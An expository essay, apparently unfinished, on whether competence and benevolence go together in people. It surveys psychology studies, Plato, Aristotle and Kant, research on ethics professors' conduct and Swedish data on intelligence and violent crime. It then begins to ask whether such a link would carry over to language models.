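# Whether competence and benevolence go together in people, and whether the link would carry over to artificial agents

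## What it means to say that competence and benevolence are correlated

Competence is the ability to achieve aims, and benevolence is care for the good of others for its own sake. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether the two go together, and psychologists have tried to measure how they vary between people. The question also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because anyone who believes that more competent people are more benevolent may expect the same of more competent machines.

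Many people think that clever people are kinder, while many others think they are more ruthless, and psychologists have found versions of both beliefs. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, asked British participants to imagine either a man called Tom or an AI, whose intelligence experts had rated as either extremely high or very low. Participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, and they also thought the intelligent Tom less dangerous than the unintelligent one. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019), in *The cynical genius illusion*, asked 195 people to choose between a cynic, who thinks that most people would lie or cheat for gain, and an idealist for a list of tasks and abilities. On average, participants picked the cynic for 70 per cent of the intellectual items but only 6 per cent of social tasks such as cheering up a lovesick teenager.

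Stavrova and Ehlebracht then tested the belief that cynics are smarter against data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries and found that cynics generally did worse on tests of ability. This result does not settle whether clever people are ruthless, because by "cynic" they mean someone with a low opinion of other people's motives, whose own motives may be decent.

Impressions are an unreliable guide to how the two traits are related. Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt, in *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception*, had two groups rate the same 50 photographs of faces for intelligence and warmth. One group rated every face for one trait before starting on the other, and the faces that seemed more intelligent also seemed warmer. The other group rated each face for both traits before moving on to the next, and the faces that seemed more intelligent seemed colder. Psychologists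 call the positive pattern a halo effect and the negative one compensation. People also use compensation to manage how they come across. According to Hotchkiss (2013), in *Downplaying positive impressions*, the psychologists Deborah Son Holoien and Susan Fiske found that people act less warmly when they want to look competent, and less competently when they want to look warm.

Part of the trouble is that the terms are too broad. Schmitz, Vanbeneden and Yzerbyt (2024) explain in *The many faces of compensation* that, in this research, "warmth" covers both friendliness and morality, and "competence" covers both ability and assertiveness. A charming liar and a gruff but honest man could therefore get the same warmth score. Researchers can't test either everyday belief until they define the terms more narrowly.

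### Competence, benevolence and good conduct

Competence can be general or specific. General competence, or intelligence, is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. Skill is competence in one field, such as surgery or chess. A brilliant physicist can't perform surgery without training, and an excellent surgeon may reason no better than her neighbours about money. A finding about intelligence test scores is therefore weak evidence about whether the best surgeons are kinder than mediocre ones. Skill also takes years of practice, often among colleagues who watch how a person behaves, and this might shape conduct in ways that intelligence alone does not.

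Benevolence is a motive, distinct from both good conduct and moral knowledge. Good conduct is honest, helpful and harmless behaviour, whatever its motive. Moral knowledge includes knowing what honesty requires, foreseeing who will get hurt and being able to explain why an act is wrong.

A person can score well on measures of competence, moral knowledge and conduct and still lack benevolence. Suppose a financial adviser persuades retired clients to put their savings into a fund that does not exist. He is highly competent and knows a great deal about morality. He understands promises very well, because his fraud depends on people trusting them. He can predict how a client will feel on learning the truth, he knows which small acts of candour make him seem trustworthy, and he might write an excellent paper on the ethics of deception. For ten years he pays every withdrawal on time out of newer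 clients' deposits, remembers birthdays and gives to the local hospital. A researcher who surveyed his clients in the ninth year would have rated his conduct highly too.

The reverse case, benevolence without competence, is more common. A devoted friend who knows nothing about medicine may harm a sick person by urging them to give up an effective treatment. Good conduct requires some competence as well as a decent motive, so a study may find that good conduct is linked to intelligence even if intelligent people care no more about others than anyone else does.

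Myers and Everett make the same distinction, calling the two traits "moral competence" and "moral motivation". They cite research on psychopathy suggesting that some people can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well without feeling any motivation to follow them. They also tested whether ordinary people separate the two, and found that people do distinguish them but treat intelligence as evidence of both. Their study of 353 people defined intelligence strictly as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is working towards, a definition with no moral content. Participants still rated the more intelligent agent, human or AI, as having more moral knowledge and more concern for others. With the other factors in the design controlled for, the described level of intelligence accounted for about half of the variation in ratings of moral knowledge and about a sixth of the variation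 in ratings of motivation.

Studies of intelligence and morality can seem to disagree because they measure different things. Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, reports that among more than 15,000 Australian adults, the more intelligent were more likely to endorse benevolence as a value. The online magazine GOOD reports that people with higher scores on reasoning tests rated care, equality and several other values as less important to their moral identity, but cautions that this is not an argument that smarter people behave worse. Tyshko (2020), in *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds*, reports that highly intelligent people are more likely to help others. The first study measured which values people endorse, the second how far they build their idea of themselves around moral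 values, and the third what they do. None of the three studies measured benevolence directly, because researchers have to infer it from answers and actions.

### Reading a correlation

A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two traits vary together in a given group. If r is 1, you could calculate a person's score on one trait exactly from their score on the other. If r is 0, knowing one trait doesn't improve a straight-line prediction of the other. If r is negative, people with more of one trait tend to have less of the other.

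Suppose that competence and benevolence correlate at r = 0.2 among 1,000 people, and that both traits follow a bell curve. Five hundred people are above the median (the middle value) in competence. With no correlation, 250 of them would be expected to be above the median in benevolence too. At r = 0.2, the expected number is 282, and the other 218 are in the less benevolent half. A person above the median on one trait therefore has about a 56 per cent chance of being above it on the other.

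That figure comes from a short piece of geometry. Measure each trait from its average, in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual unit of spread; about two thirds of people lie within one of the average). Then write a person's benevolence B in terms of competence C and a remainder E, which stands for everything about benevolence that is unrelated to competence:

B = r·C + √(1 − r²)·E

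Plot each person as a point, with C running across and E running up. The points form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from the centre. People above the median in competence fill the right half of it, an angle of 180 degrees. Those who are above the median in benevolence too fill a wedge within that half, with an angle of 90 degrees plus arcsin(r). The chance is the wedge's share of the half, which works out, with the angle in radians, as

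1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.2 the wedge is 101.5 degrees wide, and 101.5 divided by 180 is 0.564.

Squaring r gives the share of the variance in one trait that the other accounts for, here 4 per cent. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so using competence to guess each person's benevolence, instead of guessing the average for everyone, would reduce the average squared error by 4 per cent.

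| r | Chance of being above the median on one trait, given above the median on the other | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% |

A correlation of 0.2 is nearly useless for deciding whether to trust a particular clever stranger. It can still matter to an institution that picks thousands of people, because a small improvement in the odds adds up over many choices.

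### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Competence and benevolence go together" can mean any of these:

- Inseparability: the two cannot come apart, so nobody could be highly competent and lack benevolence.
- Tendency: in some group, the more competent people are on average more benevolent.
- Causation: gaining competence makes a person more benevolent.
- Extremes: the most competent people are also the most benevolent.

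A single real swindler like the one described above would refute inseparability, at least for ordinary competence, but not the tendency. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, also denies inseparability, and Myers and Everett note that it is fully compatible with a positive correlation in practice. An argument for inseparability may also give little support to the tendency. Even if a philosopher proved that a perfectly wise agent would have to be good, we could not use the proof to predict anything about a population in which nobody is perfectly wise.

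Competence and benevolence can tend to go together without competence causing benevolence. A secure childhood might foster both, or kindness might increase competence by attracting teachers and collaborators. The way researchers chose their subjects can also create a link or hide one. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a finding that people with higher cognitive ability hold moral values less strongly, but cautions that the data cannot show whether intelligence weakens the values or the values affect intelligence.

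Ordinary people seem to feel the difference between a tendency and a cause. Participants who read that Tom was very intelligent thought him less dangerous than participants who read that he was not. In a companion study, Myers and Everett told participants that Tom had begun with very low intelligence and then taken a pill that made him superhumanly clever. This time they saw him as more dangerous afterwards. A man who has always been clever presumably comes with an upbringing, an education and a reputation to lose; the pill supplies only the cleverness. (It also supplies far more of it, which may account for some of the alarm.)

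Even a causal link between competence and benevolence would not show that the most competent people are the most benevolent. Gregory Lewis explains why in *Why the tails come apart* (2014). He imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are independent. For every ten people four standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are roughly 500 at three. None of the ten is likely to be exceptionally conscientious as well, but several of the 500 probably are, and those few end up richer than all ten. So although intelligence raises wealth at every level in this model, the richest person is unlikely to be the most intelligent.

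If competence and benevolence are bell-shaped traits with correlation r, a person's expected benevolence is r times their competence, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. About one person in 30,000 is four standard deviations above average in competence. At r = 0.5, which is strong for the social sciences, such a person should be about two standard deviations above average in benevolence. At r = 0.2, the expected figure is 0.8, and roughly one in five such people would be less benevolent than the median person.

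Lewis's argument assumes that the average keeps rising all the way up, but sometimes it stops. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) tested whether the best-paid jobs go to the most intelligent people, using Swedish records on 59,000 men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023) quotes their finding that ability and wages were strongly related overall, but that above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. The wide range of very high salaries might explain some of the flattening, since a small rise in ability would be spread across it. It cannot explain the dip, because stretching the pay scale cannot turn a rise into a fall. The study did not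 measure kindness, but it clearly shows that a strong overall link can fail to hold at the top.

### From people to language models

A correlation coefficient describes only the group in which it was measured. The correlation will carry over to a new population only if its causes are also present there, and artificial agents acquire their abilities and conduct differently from people.

The AI systems most people know are language models. Developers train a large network of adjustable numbers to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, changing the numbers a little each time to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, a sermon as readily as a fraudster's letter. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions. In reinforcement learning,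 the model produces answers or attempts tasks, human raters or an automatic check score the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored higher. The model's abilities and behaviour both depend on the text, examples and scores that its developers choose.

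## Whether skill and moral knowledge can be separated from good will

Philosophers who think that competence and benevolence are inseparable argue that a person who truly knew what was good and bad would act on that knowledge. On their view, the swindler with the imaginary fund, though clever, must lack some of it.

### Wrongdoing as a mistake

The best-known version of this argument is in Plato's *Protagoras* (translated 1924), a dialogue in which Socrates questions Protagoras, who teaches virtue for a fee. Most people, Socrates remarks, think of knowledge as a slave that passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. He thinks that knowledge is in charge. His argument, which philosophers call Socratic intellectualism, goes roughly like this:

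1. Everyone wants what is good, and prefers more of it to less.
2. What makes a thing good is the pleasure it brings, or the pain it prevents, over the long run.
3. So anyone who does the worse of two acts, when free to do the better, has misjudged how much pleasure and pain the acts would bring.
4. Misjudging is a kind of ignorance, so nobody who knows which act is better does the worse one.
5. Virtue is therefore knowledge, and vice is ignorance.

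Socrates gets the second premise by asking why people call some pleasures bad. He thinks they can only point to the disease or poverty that follows. Likewise, they call military service and painful medical treatment good because of what comes later.

Socrates then uses that premise to answer the objection from weakness of will, which is doing what you know to be worse because pleasure overcomes you. Suppose an evening's drinking adds five units of pleasure and the hangover takes away eight. A drinker who knows both numbers and wants only the best total has no reason to drink. If he drinks anyway, something must have made the hangover look smaller than the pleasure. Socrates says this happens because near pleasures look bigger than far ones, just as near objects do, and that an "art of measurement" that corrects for distance would save us from the mistake.

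Most people will still feel that they have seen a counterexample, such as a smoker who lights a cigarette while sincerely saying that she will regret it. The Socratic reply is that she doesn't really know it at that moment. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* similarly compares the weak-willed person to a drunk reciting verses he doesn't take in. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) quotes the Ming-dynasty Confucian Wang Shouren, who also held that whoever fails to practise a truth does not know it at all. But the only evidence for the smoker's ignorance is that she lit the cigarette. If acting badly is enough to prove that someone lacked knowledge, then "nobody knowingly does wrong" is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about people who know things in the ordinary sense.

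The hedonism in the second premise also matters, because if pleasure is the only good, knowingly choosing less of it looks absurd. But if there are several kinds of good, a person can see that keeping a promise is more important than a pleasant afternoon and still want the afternoon.

Even if the argument worked, it would show only that knowledge makes people prudent. The pleasures and pains that Socrates weighs belong to the person choosing, and the swindler may have measured his own accurately. The argument supports benevolence only with an extra assumption, which is easiest to see in Plato's discussion of courage. Protagoras agrees that going to war is honourable, that whatever is honourable is good, and that whatever is good is pleasant. The coward who stays at home must then be mistaken about what is worth fearing. But a soldier who expects to die in his first battle might reasonably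 doubt that going is the more pleasant option. In the *Gorgias* and the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates argue separately that injustice damages the soul of the person who commits it. If that is true, the swindler has miscalculated, but his skill in finance would not have taught him that.

### The expert liar

In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (translated 1926), Hippias, a travelling expert, says that Homer's Achilles is truthful and Odysseus a liar, and that the two types are opposites. Socrates asks him who could lie most reliably about three times seven hundred. An ignorant man trying to give a false answer might say 2,100 by accident. Only someone who knows the answer can be sure of avoiding it. So the good calculator is best able both to lie and to tell the truth about arithmetic, and the same goes for experts in geometry and astronomy.

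Socrates then asks whether it is better to go wrong on purpose or by accident. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't help it. The same holds for the wrestler who lets himself fall, the archer who means to miss and the doctor who deliberately harms a patient's body. If justice is also a power or a kind of knowledge, the person who does injustice on purpose would be the good man. Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates says he can't either.

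Socrates can avoid this conclusion because he adds the words "if there be such a man". According to the *Protagoras*, nobody does wrong willingly, so there is no such man. Anyone who rejects that doctrine needs to find a fault in the argument, and Aristotle found two.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle replies that a liar is someone who chooses to deceive, not merely someone who is able to. He also objects to Socrates' example that it is better to limp on purpose than because you must, because the man who limps on purpose is only imitating a limp. A man who deliberately made himself lame would be worse off than one who was lame by misfortune.

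Both replies rest on a general point about skill. Medical knowledge can produce health or disease, because whoever understands one understands the other, and the doctor's desire or choice determines which one results. But a settled state of character disposes a person toward only one of two opposites, as justice disposes a person to do just things.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls the ability to find the means to any goal cleverness, and says that it is admirable when the goal is noble and mere villainy when the goal is bad. On his account, practical wisdom combines cleverness with the right goals, so nobody can have it without being good. A bad person can still be clever, and cleverness is much closer than practical wisdom to what an intelligence test or a professional exam measures.

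Philippa Foot, in her 1978 essay *Virtues and Vices*, drew on a remark of Aristotle's to argue that a deliberate mistake counts against a person's virtue but not their skill. If a teacher misspells a word on the blackboard to show her class a common error, "I did it deliberately" is a complete defence of her spelling. If she humiliates a pupil, the same words are no defence of her kindness and make matters worse.

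Foot's test exposes the mistake in the argument of the *Hippias Minor*, where Socrates assumes that justice works like archery. It also clears up an ambiguity in phrases like "a good doctor". A doctor who expertly poisons a patient shows no lack of medical skill, but people hesitate to call him a good doctor because he has abandoned the purpose of his job.

### Virtue as a skill

Some modern philosophers think this contrast makes skill look too mechanical. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Julia Annas argues that virtue has the structure of a practical skill such as playing the piano. A learner begins by copying a teacher, but to become good she has to understand why the teacher plays that way and keep trying to improve. Someone learning honesty goes through the same stages. A child who only knows "don't lie" becomes an adult who can tell a friend that his novel is bad without crushing him.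 In *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018), Matt Stichter draws on psychological research into expertise and self-regulation, which means setting goals, monitoring your progress and adjusting what you do. He argues that virtues are skills of moral self-regulation that people acquire through practice and feedback.

The theory is persuasive about how decent people improve, since meaning well isn't enough to comfort someone and people have to learn how to do it. To answer Foot, though, its defenders also have to account for motive. One reply is that skill and virtue both involve ability and commitment, but the word "skill" refers to the ability and "virtue" to the commitment. This would explain why a pianist who stops caring about music may still count as skilled, while a person who stops caring about honesty no longer counts as honest.

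That reply seems right, but it treats the motive as separate from the abilities. The honest friend notices what will hurt, chooses the moment and finds words that he will believe. Someone with the same abilities who wanted his savings would be a very good confidence trickster.

A defender could answer that nobody would put in the years of attention it takes to become so perceptive without caring about people. That is probably true of many people, but a fraudster or a torturer has other reasons to pay attention. The skill theory therefore gives a reason to expect that social skill and benevolence tend to go together, but it allows for one without the other.

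### Moral judgement without motivation

Moral internalism is another way to link moral knowledge to good will. It is the view that sincerely judging an act right brings with it some motivation to do it. Externalists think this motivation comes from a further desire, such as wanting to be a good person, which someone could lack.

The case for internalism starts from how closely people's motives seem to follow their judgements. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith asks us to imagine someone who intends to vote for one party until an argument convinces her that the other deserves her vote. If she is a good and strong-willed person, she will now want to vote for the other party, and we'd be puzzled if she accepted the argument but had no desire to switch. Smith's version of internalism allows for failures of rationality, so depression, for example, can leave a person unmotivated to do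 what she believes is right.

Psychopaths, people with a lasting pattern of callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse, are the standard test case. Some of them can apparently say which acts are wrong as well as anyone. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked prisoners which misdeeds on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest. But a 1995 study by James Blair found psychopathic offenders worse at telling moral offences from breaches of convention, so the evidence is mixed.

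An internalist can accept that psychopaths give correct answers to moral questions but deny that they make sincere moral judgements. The philosopher R. M. Hare pointed out that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas, so that "wrong" means "what other people call wrong". Aharoni and his colleagues' task can't rule out that the prisoners used "wrong" in this sense, because they were trying to match a standard that other people had set.

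The outcome of this argument hardly matters to whether competence and benevolence go together. Even if the internalist is right and psychopaths never sincerely judge anything wrong, a psychopath may still predict well what his victims will call wrong, and the swindler needed no more moral knowledge than that. When a sincere judgement does bring "some" motivation, greed can outweigh it. Internalism also ties benevolent motives to moral judgements, which an intelligent agent might never make. This is a problem for anyone who uses the theory to predict that a superintelligent machine would be moral.

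### How ethics professors behave

If moral knowledge improved conduct even modestly, people who study ethics for a living ought to behave a little better than their colleagues. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years checking. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, set out what different theories predict:

- On the booster view, moral reflection uncovers moral truths and people act on them, so ethicists should behave better.
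- On the epiphenomenalist view, reflection changes neither attitudes nor behaviour.
- On the rationalisation view, reflective people adjust their principles to fit what they do anyway. In the "toxic" version, they also talk themselves into doing worse.
- On the ineffectual discovery view, reflection does uncover moral truths, but behaviour stays the same.

In early 2009 they sent questionnaires to 980 professors in five American states, asking first about their moral opinions and then about their own behaviour. They got 573 back, from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They could check some of the answers against records. Of the ethicists missing from the American Philosophical Association's membership list, 44 per cent claimed to be paying members, as did 39 per cent of the other philosophers missing from it, a difference that chance could easily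 explain.

In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) combine this survey with their other studies, for a total of 18 measures. They counted how often people talked during conference presentations, slammed doors, left rubbish behind and skipped registration fees. They also sent professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates and checked who replied. The table gives some of the results.

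| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Reported giving at least 3% of income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Replied to student emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Were registered organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
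| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Votes cast per year, from state records | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The results on eating meat are the most informative. Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to think that eating mammals is bad, but the difference in how many ate meat at dinner was small and of doubtful statistical significance. More ethicists did report a strictly vegetarian diet (27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of other philosophers and 14 per cent of professors outside philosophy).

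Ethicists reported giving more to charity than other philosophers, who reported giving the least of any group. But only the other philosophers seemed to be moved by a chance to give. When the researchers promised half of the sample a $10 charitable donation for returning the survey, 67 per cent of the other philosophers who received the offer responded, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not. No other group responded noticeably more often with the offer.

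One measure counted against ethicists. In leading academic libraries, 8.5 per cent of the ethics books that were off the shelf had gone missing or were more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books. (The borrowers need not have been ethics professors.)

When Schwitzgebel and Rust merged 17 of the measures, ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8 per cent of observations, compared with 21.1 per cent for other philosophers. The correlation between being an ethicist and behaving badly was r = 0.004, with a plausible range of −0.02 to 0.01. Ethicists also did not live up to their own principles more closely than other philosophers did. Across all the items, the correlation between what people thought right and what they did was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for everyone else.

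People's behaviour can fall far short of their principles, whether or not they study ethics. In *Ethicists' and Nonethicists' Responsiveness to Student E-mails*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) report that more than 80 per cent of each group said it was bad not to reply consistently to students' emails, and a similar majority claimed to answer at least 95 per cent of them. The measured reply rate was about 60 per cent, although spam filters may have caught some of the emails.

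Studies comparing ethicists' conduct with that of their colleagues have several limitations. Most measure small courtesies and behavior that is easy to count, and someone who leaves a coffee cup in a conference room may still treat her children very well. The comparison also assumes that ethicists would have behaved like their colleagues if they hadn't studied ethics. If ethics attracts people who worry about their own conduct, they may have started out worse than average and improved to the average by studying it. The groups are also all highly educated, so the studies compare people who have reflected a great deal on morality with people who have reflected on it somewhat less.

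The pattern has held up outside the United States, with one exception. In a 2019 study, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with professors in German-speaking countries. Sneddon (2020) gives the groups as 151 ethicists, 133 other philosophers and 133 professors from other fields. Hou and colleagues report a response rate of 29.5 per cent. They also report that the ethicists again behaved no better on average, and that on some issues both groups of philosophers had more lenient views than other professors. The exception was meat, on which the German-speaking ethicists held stricter views and reported acting on them.

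Hou and colleagues then ran the survey in mainland China, adding questions about breaking appointments, lying and respect for the national flag. They too found no significant difference between ethicists and other professors on most issues, except vegetarianism and paying academic membership fees. Only 8 per cent of the professors they contacted replied, and ethicists replied at almost three times the rate of the others, so this sample is weaker evidence. The respondents tended to believe that ethical reflection makes people behave better.

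These results count against a strong booster view, and Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, treat them as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over conduct. The findings on vegetarianism suggest that it has some. Someone who concludes that eating meat is wrong knows clearly what to do at every meal, whereas an ethicist who concludes that honesty matters has only learned what her colleagues already knew.

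### Competence as a multiplier of motives

If a person can have ability without good will, more ability makes someone with bad motives worse. Immanuel Kant makes this point at the start of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He writes that intelligence, courage and perseverance are good in many respects but can become extremely harmful in someone whose will is not good. He says the same of self-control and calm reflection, which ancient philosophers admired without reservation. A scoundrel's coolness makes him far more dangerous, and Kant thinks it also makes him more abominable in our eyes.

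On this picture, competence multiplies the effect of a person's motives. If motives are scored from −1 for malice to +1 for benevolence, a person's effect on others is their score times their competence. Doubling everyone's competence then doubles the good that kind people do and the harm that cruel people do. If most people are fairly kind, the total net benefit goes up.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think this total is misleading, because harming people is easier than helping them. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but hardly anyone has the chance to save as many. As knowledge spreads, more people become able to kill millions, and only one of them has to want to. In a 2008 paper, and later in their book *Unfit for the Future*, they therefore warn against using drugs, genetic technology or other means to make people cleverer without also making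 them morally better. They conclude that we should look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside traditional moral education.

Some invented numbers illustrate their worry. Suppose that in a population of a million, one person in 100,000 can build a biological weapon, one in 10,000 would like to use one, and the two traits are unrelated. The expected number of people who are both able and willing is 0.001. If cognitive enhancement makes one person in 1,000 able to build the weapon, that number rises a hundredfold to 0.1, although nobody's motives have changed. A correlation between ability and benevolence would lower both figures, but it would have to be very strong to cancel the increase.

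John Harris, a philosopher who has long defended human enhancement, argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), among other objections, that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away the freedom that gives virtue its value. Persson and Savulescu answer that the treatments they propose would make people more like those who are already kind, and that nobody thinks kind people are less free.

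Harris also argues that much wrongdoing rests on false beliefs and careless thinking, so improving people's reasoning and education is itself a form of moral enhancement. His main example is racism, since racists tend to hold false beliefs about other groups. One objection is that hostility often comes before the beliefs, in which case better reasoning would help racists justify it. Ethics professors are some evidence for this objection, because they reason about morality for a living and behave like everybody else. This evidence is not very strong, since nobody has compared them with people who reason badly.

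His remaining argument, the most practical one, is that cognitive enhancement would also produce more people who can develop vaccines, detect attacks and prevent disasters, and that delaying it would cost lives. In the invented example, the number of people who understand biological weapons rises from 10 to 1,000, and nearly all of them would rather stop an attack than launch one. Whether they could stop one depends more on technology than on character. In software, a well-meaning majority can often find and repair a weakness before anyone exploits it. But a new pathogen can spread around the world in weeks, while a vaccine takes months to develop and manufacture, so Persson and Savulescu seem to have the stronger case on biological weapons.

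## What studies of intelligence and conduct have found

The protection that a link between ability and benevolence would give depends on its strength. Psychologists have been trying to measure it for more than a century, first by rating historical monarchs and later by testing very large numbers of people. The results vary with what they measure. Men with higher intelligence test scores have far fewer convictions for violence, but people with higher scores don't describe themselves as more agreeable. When money is at stake, people with higher scores often behave better in ways that also earn them money.

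### Early measurements

In *Mental and Moral Heredity in Royalty* (1906), the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods used histories and biographical dictionaries to grade several hundred members of European royal families separately for intellect and virtue. Those with higher grades for intellect tended to have higher grades for virtue. Thirty years later, the psychologist Edward Thorndike also found a positive correlation in *The Relation Between Intellect and Morality in Rulers*.

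These grades are weak evidence because both sets came from the same books. A historian's overall opinion of a king tends to color descriptions of both his intelligence and his morals, so this halo effect alone could produce a correlation. Thorndike should have been alert to this, since he named the halo effect in 1920 after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men on quite different qualities agreed suspiciously well. Luck makes the problem worse, because a ruler whose war went badly is likely to look both stupid and wicked.

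Clara Chassell's *The Relation Between Morality and Intellect* (1935) compiles studies of prisoners, delinquents, schoolchildren and students. The correlations were mostly positive and low, usually between about 0.1 and 0.4. Many of them have the same weakness as the royal grades, since a teacher who rates a pupil's character usually knows the pupil's marks. The studies of prisoners leave out everyone who committed a crime and got away with it.

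By 1940 Thorndike had written that intelligence is "correlated with virtue and goodwill toward men". Ackerman (2018), in *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations*, points out that Thorndike gave no data for this. Ackerman also describes a review by Irving Lorge, from about the same time, of roughly 200 correlations between intelligence and personality scales. They ranged from −0.49 to 0.79, so individual studies could be cited as evidence that intelligent people have better characters or worse ones, but the median was 0.04.

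### Violent crime

Sweden's public records allow a much better test, because until 2007 nearly every Swedish man took an intelligence test when called up for military service, and the courts keep a register of convictions. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, linked the test scores and conviction records of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. The scores were on a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The researchers looked for any conviction for a violent offence between 1973 and 2009, including homicide, assault, robbery, threats and arson but not sexual offences.

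Among the men with brothers in the data, those with no violent conviction had an average intelligence score of 5.2, and those with at least one such conviction averaged 3.8. The conviction rate fell at every step up the scale, whereas in the Swedish earnings data average ability levelled off among the best-paid men.

To express the strength of the association as one number, Frisell and his colleagues used a probit model. It assumes that each man has an underlying liability to be convicted, that chance and unmeasured causes spread this liability out in a bell curve, and that a man gets a conviction if his liability is above a threshold. With each extra point on the test, liability fell by 0.19 standard deviations of that bell curve. About 6.6 per cent of the men with full brothers in the study had a violent conviction. For a group like that, the model implies conviction rates of roughly:

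- 11 per cent for men who scored 3, one standard deviation below average
- 6 per cent for men who scored 5
- 2.5 per cent for men who scored 7

Poverty or a chaotic home might cause both low scores and violence. When the researchers adjusted for family income, having a single mother and the size of the town, the coefficient changed only from −0.19 to −0.18. But such records describe a childhood crudely, so the researchers also compared brothers, who usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood. If those things explained the whole association, the brother with the higher score would be just as likely as the other to have a conviction.

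A man with a higher intelligence score than his brother was less likely to have a conviction, but the gap was smaller than between unrelated men. The coefficient relating scores to convictions was −0.10 within 119,195 pairs of full brothers, −0.13 for half-brothers who grew up together and −0.16 for half-brothers who grew up apart. If the coefficient is −0.10 and about 6 per cent of men with a score of 5 have a conviction, the rates for scores of 3 and 7 are about 8 and 4 per cent.

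Some of that drop comes from errors in the test, such as a low score on a bad morning. These errors matter more when a man is compared with his brother than with strangers, because brothers' true abilities differ less. Frisell and colleagues calculated that if family background had played no part, the brothers' coefficient would have been −0.17 with a test reliability of 0.9 and −0.14 with a reliability of 0.8. They thought the true reliability was somewhere in that range. The observed −0.10 is weaker than either figure, so something that brothers share probably accounts for part of the association, but most of it remains.

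The link that remains when brothers are compared may still not be an effect of intelligence. Brothers differ in impulsiveness about as much as in intelligence, so comparing them does not remove its influence. An impulsive boy might learn less at school, do worse on the test and get into more fights. The comparison still makes a causal effect more believable than it was. The only two earlier sibling studies, one of 105 delinquents and their siblings and one of 411 twins, found no significant link within families, but they were far too small to settle the matter.

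### Clever offenders who escape conviction

A conviction requires someone to report the crime, the police to find a suspect and a court to believe the evidence. Clever offenders may plan better, leave fewer traces and say less when questioned. Frisell and his colleagues think this explains part of their result.

Self-report studies ask people what offenses they have committed, so they can include offenders who were never caught. In 1988, Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva used this method to test whether low intelligence scores are linked to delinquency only because less intelligent offenders are caught more often. Among 13-year-olds in Dunedin, New Zealand, they compared delinquents whom the police had caught with others who admitted delinquent acts but had no police record. If intelligence mainly helped people avoid detection, the second group should have scored higher. The two groups had similar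 scores, and both scored lower than children who reported no delinquency. Differences in who gets caught therefore can't fully explain the link, at least at that age. However, 13-year-olds don't commit many crimes that take planning, which is where intelligence would help most.

For *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson asked several hundred adults with exceptionally high IQs about 72 offences, from violence to white-collar crime and professional misconduct, and interviewed 44 of them. The high-IQ group reported at least as much offending as a comparison group with lower scores, and much of it had never led to a conviction.

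Oleson's finding is weaker evidence than the Swedish data because he relied on volunteers, and very clever people who have broken the law in interesting ways have more reason than most to volunteer for a study of criminal geniuses. His respondents also reported many minor offences, whereas the Swedish register covers violence serious enough to reach court. Both findings can be true. Robbing a shop is a bad choice for nearly everyone, and a worse one for someone who could earn a good salary, but fraud and tax evasion can pay well, and the police are less likely to notice them.

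The Swedish results are therefore weak evidence about benevolence, since conviction records can't distinguish men who don't want to hurt anyone from men who hold back because they foresee being prosecuted.

### Agreeableness, compassion and honesty

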